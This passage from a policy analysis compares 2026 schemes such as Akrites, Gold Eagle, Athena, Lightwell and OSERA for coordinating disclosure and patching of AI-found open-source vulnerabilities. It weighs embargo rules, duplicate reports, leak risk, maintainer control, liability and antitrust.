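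The publication rule also has a gap. If Akrites waits both for the embargo to end and for the project to accept a patch, a project that never accepts one could keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Project Zero and CERT/CC adopted fixed deadlines to prevent this. Akrites could close the gap by setting a final publication deadline for every finding, regardless of the project's policy.

### Thirty per cent duplicates

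Akrites received thousands of reports in its first two months, and Robinson estimated that 30% were duplicates. If there were 3,000 reports, removing the duplicates would save maintainers a lot of tedious reading but still leave 2,100 to fix.

Robinson wants the platform to take in tens of thousands of reports and produce "dozens to hundreds" of patches a day. Across all the projects Anthropic reported to between May and November, maintainers patched about three of its findings a day. Even 50 patches a day from Akrites would be more than 15 times as many, and somebody has to review each one. The engineers that members lend may therefore be more useful reviewing patches, once projects know and trust them, than writing more patches.

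Duplicate reports could also help Akrites decide how long to keep a flaw secret. Jacob Bachmeyer suggested that projects treat a duplicate report as a signal to end an embargo. A single maintainer often can't see the duplicate because it may go somewhere else, but Akrites can see it and could then shorten the embargo.

That would partly answer Jonathan Corbet, a longtime kernel developer and editor of the news site LWN, who questioned the whole design when Akrites launched. The founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, calls confidentiality "non-negotiable" and describes an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package as in effect a weapon. Corbet argued, much as Torvalds had, that keeping flaws found by language models secret might only delay the fixes. One person replied that once the easy flaws are gone, finding the rest takes someone who knows the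 project and can guide the model carefully. Another thought a short private period was worthwhile because it lets maintainers look for similar mistakes before attackers do.

Each side is probably right about different flaws, and a duplicate report is one of the few signs of which kind of flaw a project is dealing with.

### Whether Akrites is running

Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, reported on 19 August that Akrites should start accepting automated reports in September. The team had a first draft of its tools, and members' experts were starting a penetration test and a security audit. After that, the team planned to run both real and invented reports through the system. The software is based on VINCE, and Akrites intends to release its version for anyone to use.

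There seems to be no public confirmation that the platform opened on time, nor any list of flaws fixed through it. A delay wouldn't be a bad sign in itself, since a platform that stores unfixed flaws should pass its security audit before it opens. But Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which had joined none of the coalitions, told Infosecurity Magazine that starting and promoting such a project is much easier than handling disclosures at scale. He reasonably wanted to see public evidence of disclosures.

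### Athena, Lightwell and OSERA

Akrites exists to get fixes into the original projects. The other three industry schemes mainly protect the organisations that pay for them, although they also send fixes upstream in some form.

Athena began when BNY and JPMorganChase told Chainguard that their AI models were finding more open-source flaws than they could fix. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, set up Athena in June with customers and partners that include Cisco, Cloudflare and Docker. Members pool the flaws they find, and Chainguard privately patches and rebuilds the affected software, which members can install before the flaws become public. Security companies in the group add rules for detecting or blocking attacks, so members have some protection even when no clean patch exists. In Lorenc's account, coordinated disclosure to the original projects is the last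 step.

Lorenc said Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July, 42% of them critical or high severity. That total is larger than the number of candidates Anthropic had in October after six months of scanning. It may well include duplicates, unconfirmed findings or flaws that were already public, so it is a poor measure of how many new problems Athena has solved.

Lightwell is a product from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. The companies said they would put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into it. Its top tier, Clearinghouse Premier, is for companies that can't move to the newest version of a package because their systems depend on an older one. The customer reports a flaw, usually one it found with a strong AI model of its own. Red Hat checks it, writes a backport (a version of the fix that works in the older release), agrees on the fix with the original project and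 sends the customer a signed package.

Only founding partners could use this tier at first, with new members expected from about October 2026. Early adopters include eleven banks and payment companies. A second service, Lightwell Network, provides a stream of signed packages with their source code and a list of components. IBM has offered it free to more than 185 research universities and 100 large non-profit groups and think tanks.

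The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) comes from FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for financial companies. Its members, including Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and TD Bank, share the cost of fixing each flaw once instead of fixing it separately. Contracted vendors maintain the fixes for older versions for 12 or 24 months. In a pilot, the group fixed four important Java frameworks and at first released the riskiest versions through a members-only store. Where the original project can't take a fix, OSERA keeps a fixed public copy of the code.

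These schemes receive far more money than maintainers do. IBM and Red Hat's $5 billion is 400 times the $12.5 million in grants that the Linux Foundation announced in March. The comparison is rough because the $5 billion presumably pays for an existing workforce of 20,000 engineers, at $250,000 each. Still, customers will pay for a package that keeps their own systems running, whereas nobody charges for a fix that everyone can download.

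### Protection for those who pay first

The strongest complaint about Athena is that it protects its members while everyone else is still exposed. A hospital that uses the same library but has never heard of Chainguard has to wait for the public fix.

Athena's defenders reasonably argue that the banks found the flaws but couldn't repair them, so many would have stayed in the banks' files without it. They add that a successful attack on a large bank also hurts its customers. The fees pay engineers to write patches that the original project may later adopt, and Linux distributors have had early access for years. Máirín Duffy of Red Hat told Infosecurity Magazine that she sees each of the efforts "as additive".

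The distributors' arrangement is fairer than Athena's, though, because it has a 14-day limit and bans using early notice for anything but protecting users. Some members of the list, such as FreeBSD, give their systems away, so anyone can benefit on the day of release. Athena's early fixes go to customers and partners of Chainguard, the company that writes them, which earns more if early access is valuable.

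Private fixes can also reveal a flaw, as the public patch for Dirty Frag did. Every member that installs an Athena build can compare it with the old version and get a strong clue to a flaw that the public can't yet fix. A detection rule gives a similar clue, because it has to describe an attack to detect it.

Mehran Farimani, the chief executive of RapidFort, another security vendor, warned in the Akrites announcement against splitting open source up "behind proprietary walls". The warning is sound, even though his company has its own products to sell. To deal with most of the problem, Athena should send the patch to the original project on the day its members receive it, and publish within 14 days unless the maintainers ask for longer. Lightwell is already closer to this, because Red Hat agrees the fix with the project before it builds the customer's package. OSERA's early releases are easier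 to defend when the flaw is already public and the newest version has a fix, since everyone else can upgrade.

### The bodies compared

| Body | Who may submit | Who sees a flaw early | Who sets the order | Who fixes | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | AI companies, infrastructure operators and others who volunteer | Its government and industry staff, CERT/CC and affected vendors | The staff, by a method the government hasn't explained | Vendors and maintainers, with help from its engineers | Launch statements and guidance, but apparently no results |
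| CERT/CC, through VINCE | Anyone, sometimes anonymously | Its analysts and the vendors in the case | Its analysts, using SSVC | Vendors and maintainers | The flaw, normally after 45 days |
| Akrites | Members, other coalitions and outside finders who include a patch | The response team, then maintainers | The response team, using members' lists | Finders and lent engineers write patches, and maintainers review them | The flaw, after the embargo and an accepted patch |
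| Athena | Coalition members | Chainguard and members | Apparently Chainguard | Chainguard | The flaw, after members have protection |
| Lightwell Premier | Paying customers | Red Hat, the customer and the original project | Red Hat | Red Hat | Signed packages for customers |
| OSERA | Member financial companies | Members and contracted vendors | Members together | Contracted vendors and shared engineers | Fixes, some of them to members first |

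The membership lists overlap. JPMorganChase belongs to Akrites and Athena and is an early adopter of Lightwell, and Goldman Sachs is in both Lightwell and OSERA. A bank that finds a flaw in a Java library could reasonably report it to any of these groups, to Gold Eagle, or directly to the maintainer. Reporting it to three of them would create duplicates, which the clearing houses are meant to remove.

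Akrites intends to bring these streams together, with Athena, Lightwell and OSERA sending it their findings. Its founders promised "one confidential, trusted place", but a person replying to Corbet compared the effort to the old joke in which an attempt to replace 14 competing standards produces a fifteenth. Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that he and other organisers hoped to work together, and that every flaw would have "some flowchart about who you tell in what order", which somebody needs to publish.

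### Coordinating the people outside

Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle might at best save its participants some computing power, because a clearing house can coordinate only those who take part. She told Cybersecurity Dive that the government could more realistically aim to stop its own agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

Akrites's members arguably matter more than their number suggests, because they include the three AI companies that run some of the largest known scans. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told ReversingLabs that the 19 founders had been scanning the same libraries separately and sending in duplicate reports, so coordinating them alone would save maintainers some work. Such coordination would have done less for the Linux kernel, where the duplicates came from many independent researchers.

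It isn't obvious that fewer scans would be better. Computing is the cheap part of the process, and the CyberGym-E2E results suggest that two good scans often find different flaws. If a clearing house told a second company to skip a library because Anthropic had scanned it last month, that might save a few hundred dollars but leave a serious bug undiscovered. Merging the reports helps maintainers without that risk.

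Coordination could improve scanning by pointing people to neglected code. Akrites or Gold Eagle could publish a list of projects with the date of each one's last serious scan, but not the results. Researchers outside the coalition could use the list too, which would get around Moussouris's objection. Attackers would learn which projects nobody had checked, but they can already scan those projects cheaply.

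### One store or twenty copies

A clearing house also gathers unfixed flaws in one place, where a thief could take them all. The Treasury's record, including the FinCEN breach, doesn't inspire confidence. The Congressional Research Service raised the same concern about the sensitive cyber data that the order would concentrate in federal systems. The founders of Akrites argue the other way in their letter, saying that each additional company holding an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely.

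Whether the founders are right depends on how many organisations know about a flaw before it is fixed. If all 19 founding members have found the same flaw, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.99^19, or about 17%. If only one member knew about the flaw and passed it to a clearing house with the same 1% chance, the risk would be about 2%. But if all 19 keep their copies and also send them to the clearing house, there are 20 holders and the risk rises slightly, to about 18%.

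A clearing house reduces the risk from a single flaw only if it reduces the number of copies of its details held elsewhere. Akrites could require members to delete the technical details once it confirms that a finding is a duplicate, keeping just a fingerprint to show what they knew and when. A single theft could still expose everything in the clearing house's store, and the best protection is to keep that store small by fixing flaws quickly and accepting no more than the engineers can handle.

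### Using the institutions that already exist

Alex Stamos of Corridor, who thinks the private sector is already doing a great job, would not have built Gold Eagle. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should instead replace the staff and rebuild the partnerships that CISA lost under the Trump administration. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy work at the Department of Homeland Security, also couldn't see why the government needed a new clearing house when it could put more resources into existing ones.

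Corridor is a member of Athena, so Stamos was partly praising his own side. His claim is also more accurate about finding flaws than fixing them, since by November maintainers had patched so few of the flaws Anthropic reported. His claim about the Treasury is stronger. CISA was already using VINCE and CERT/CC, the parts of Gold Eagle with a track record. The new parts are software for handling reports in bulk and a committee of departments, and CISA could have run both.

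CISA describes Gold Eagle as a supplement to private and community efforts. If so, the most useful thing Congress could fund is probably more analysts at CERT/CC. They would help with reports from Gold Eagle, from ordinary researchers and from scanners that can't reach a maintainer, and they would still be useful if a later administration closed Gold Eagle.

### What maintainers have a say in

The Linux Foundation promises that Akrites will return fixes to projects "on maintainers' terms". Maintainers can apply their own embargo policy and reject patches. They have less influence over which projects count as critical and over the queue, which follows the members' lists. Of the 19 founding members, only the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, represents a community of open-source developers. Its director, Rebecca Rumbul, said in the announcement that the industry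 had taken maintainers' goodwill for granted for too long.

Some developers are suspicious of Akrites. Eli Schwartz wrote on the oss-security list that he had heard it would make itself "maintainer of last resort" for projects that didn't fix their code fast enough. He thought the companies involved should have paid those maintainers years ago instead of offering to "fix it without you". The Linux Foundation's announcement, however, reserves the role for critical packages with no active maintainer.

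Much depends on how Akrites defines "active" and "critical". Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, asked about both, according to The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response*. A volunteer who takes three months off after having a child might look inactive to a response team handling a serious flaw. Akrites could publish a repaired copy without permission, because the licence lets anyone do so. Taking over the original package name is a much bigger step, because users' systems would then install whatever Akrites released. People have good reason to be nervous when control of a package changes hands. In 2024, somebody who had patiently won the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, secretly added a back door to it.

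Akrites could reduce the suspicion by publishing how it decides that a project is inactive, trying several contacts over a stated number of days, announcing the takeover, and handing the package back if the maintainer returns. It could also give maintainers seats on whatever body decides these cases.

### What other countries have a say in

Gold Eagle is an American programme for American systems. In its launch statement, the White House talks about defending the American people and infrastructure, and gives no role to other governments. A maintainer in Brazil may get a report through VINCE, but has no part in deciding which flaws are urgent. Akrites has promised to align with "government efforts" in general, but only two of its founders, Ericsson and Vodafone, have their headquarters outside the United States. China's restrictions on sending undisclosed flaws abroad will keep many Chinese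 findings out of all these bodies.

Boris Cipot, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, compared Akrites to the European Vulnerability Database, which the EU runs. The comparison is limited because the database gives Europe a shared framework for information and disclosure but doesn't lend engineers to write patches.

A government can also help by paying projects directly, without running a clearing house. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency funded a 2024 security audit of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known. Follow-up work found early signs of a serious problem. On 21 October 2026 the PHP project fixed two critical flaws, one of which came from that problem. In some conditions, the flaws could let a stranger run code on a server. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that a safe fix required hard choices about compatibility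 and third-party extensions, and that money for engineers made the final stage of the work possible.

The PHP fix went to everyone at once, and no foreign agency had to decide what was urgent for PHP. But about two years passed between the audit and the release. The PHP Foundation blamed a lack of resources and weaknesses in its own decision-making. A clearing house might have noticed that a dangerous finding had gone unfixed, but paid engineers were still needed to fix it. Public money for projects and a central record of overdue findings would therefore work well together.

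### Liability and antitrust

Companies hesitate to tell a government about an unfixed flaw in their products because customers might sue, regulators might open an inquiry, or a journalist might obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies know little about what protection they would get, and suggested changing the law to protect those who report in good faith.

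The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. When a company meets its conditions, the act shields it from liability for sharing threat information, exempts the information from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privilege. It also gives antitrust protection to companies that work together on security. This matters to the private coalitions as much as to Gold Eagle, because agreements between competitors on when to release a fix, or who should receive it first, would normally draw antitrust scrutiny.

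K&L Gates warns that the protection isn't automatic. Lawyers can't assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government. The act lapsed in September 2025 and was then revived by short extensions with gaps between them. When Gold Eagle opened, the act was authorized only until 30 September 2026. A White House official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". A company should check that the act is in force on the day it submits a flaw, and ask for the same protections in a contract in case it isn't.

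Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research centre, which must stay independent and generally can't compete with private companies. Those rules make it a good custodian of other people's secrets, but its sponsor is the Department of War, and K&L Gates notes that such centres owe their sponsor full disclosure of their affairs. Submitters therefore can't be sure that a flaw sent to VINCE will stay out of reach of the department, which includes the NSA.

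Companies outside the coalitions could also bring antitrust complaints. A small vendor that can't afford to join Athena, or can't spare an engineer for Akrites, might argue that its larger rivals get protection earlier and then advertise it. Akrites can reduce that risk by letting anyone submit a valid finding and by telling every tier about flaws at the same time. A commercial product like Lightwell has more freedom to favour its customers, though the argument would be more serious if most large banks and cloud companies joined the same few schemes.

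Moussouris would change the incentives instead of only protecting the companies that share. She suggests that governments consider making commercial vendors liable for insecure software, pay open-source maintainers, and require vendors to spend a percentage of their closed-source profits on the libraries they use. Vendors would resist the spending requirement, and somebody would have to decide which libraries get the money. But the requirement would reach companies that never join a coalition, which neither Gold Eagle nor Akrites can do.
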